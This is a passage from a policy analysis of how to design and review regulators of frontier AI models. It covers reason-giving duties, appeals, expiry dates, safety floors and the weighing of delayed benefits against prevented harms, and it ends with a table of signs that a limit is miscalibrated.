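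Misuse of a regulator's power is easier to detect when the regulator must give reasons for its decisions. Khan wants changes to binding rules to go through notice, public comment and a reasoned explanation. This process lets companies plan and makes quiet lobbying harder. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to state the facts behind a final order, the criteria for lifting any emergency order and any fix that would remove the risk. The Secretary must also send Congress a copy within three days.

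Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of each major decision, made before anyone acts on it, that shows who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who decided. They propose this mainly for developers, but an overseer could keep the same record of its approvals and refusals. A later review would judge whether the overseer had answered warnings and admitted uncertainty. If the review judged only outcomes, the overseer could look good by approving very little, like the surgeon in their paper who lowers his patients' death rate by refusing to treat the sick.

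If only developers can appeal, courts can reverse wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, which can undo an overseer's tilt toward caution. For example, if the overseer wrongly blocks ten models and wrongly approves ten, and courts reverse half of the wrongful refusals, five wrongful refusals and all ten wrongful approvals remain. The law could also let an independent public advocate challenge approvals. These challenges would delay some good releases, so the advocate should have to show evidence of serious danger.

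### Expiry dates and reviews

Orders aimed at a particular danger should expire soon, since the danger may pass, but the institution that issues them needs to last longer. ARI would end its whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with staggered reviews of each function in the later years and a review of each by the Government Accountability Office. Nine years is long enough for most preparation, but a developer facing a two-year project in year eight has a reason to wait until it knows whether Congress will renew the scheme. Congress could avoid this by voting on renewal two or three years before the scheme expires.

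ARI also proposes a safety floor that can only rise. Developers could use new techniques, but the public's margin of safety could never fall below the level set in the previous cycle. This would prevent backsliding, but it would also lock in mistakes. An overseer that could never reverse a strict standard might hesitate to adopt one after a first incident. Temporary measures should therefore not count toward the floor until the overseer has confirmed the danger.

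Reviews of an overseer's decisions have to count delayed benefits as well as prevented harms, because counting only prevented harms can make a harmful delay look like a success. Suppose an overseer delays 20 models by a month each, and each delay deprives the public of 2 units of benefit. Tests find serious faults in three of the models, each of which had a 10% chance of causing 100 units of damage. Counting only prevented harm gives an expected gain of 30 units, but subtracting the 40 units of lost benefits gives an expected net loss of 10.

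Gan's model shows how to write limits on such losses into the regulator's mandate. The regulator can't deprive customers of more than a set amount of service, about 2.1 months' worth in the main comparison, or delay any level of capability by more than 12 months. In the model, slowing research hurts customers in two ways, because it delays both better models and the computing power that research would have freed. A review that counted only the missing products would therefore understate the loss.

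Reviewers should look for signs that a limit is wrong. They should count separate causes rather than incidents, because a single shared shock can produce many complaints, overrides or missed deadlines at once. In the table, "too tight" means that a limit restricts the overseer too much.

| Limit | Sign that it is too tight | Sign that it is too loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override | The overseer relaxes standards in ordinary years to avoid being overruled | Costs soar in a crisis and the overseer barely moves |
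| Floor on strictness | The overseer keeps asking the legislature for permission to relax a standard | Standards fall whenever a deadline approaches, without reaching the floor |
| Ceiling on strictness | Standards are at the ceiling while the estimated danger keeps rising | Standards stay very strict although tests of delayed models rarely find serious faults |
| Emergency powers | An incident happens while officials wait for permission to act | Officials renew orders without new evidence |
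| Deadlines | Developers release models before testing is finished | Models wait for weeks while nobody tests them |
| Duty to give reasons | Staff spend more time on paperwork than on testing | Every refusal uses the same few sentences |
| Appeals | The overseer blocks only models it is certain to win a case about | Reviewers find clear errors that no court corrected |
| Expiry dates | Developers stop preparing as the date approaches | Restrictions outlast the fault that caused them |
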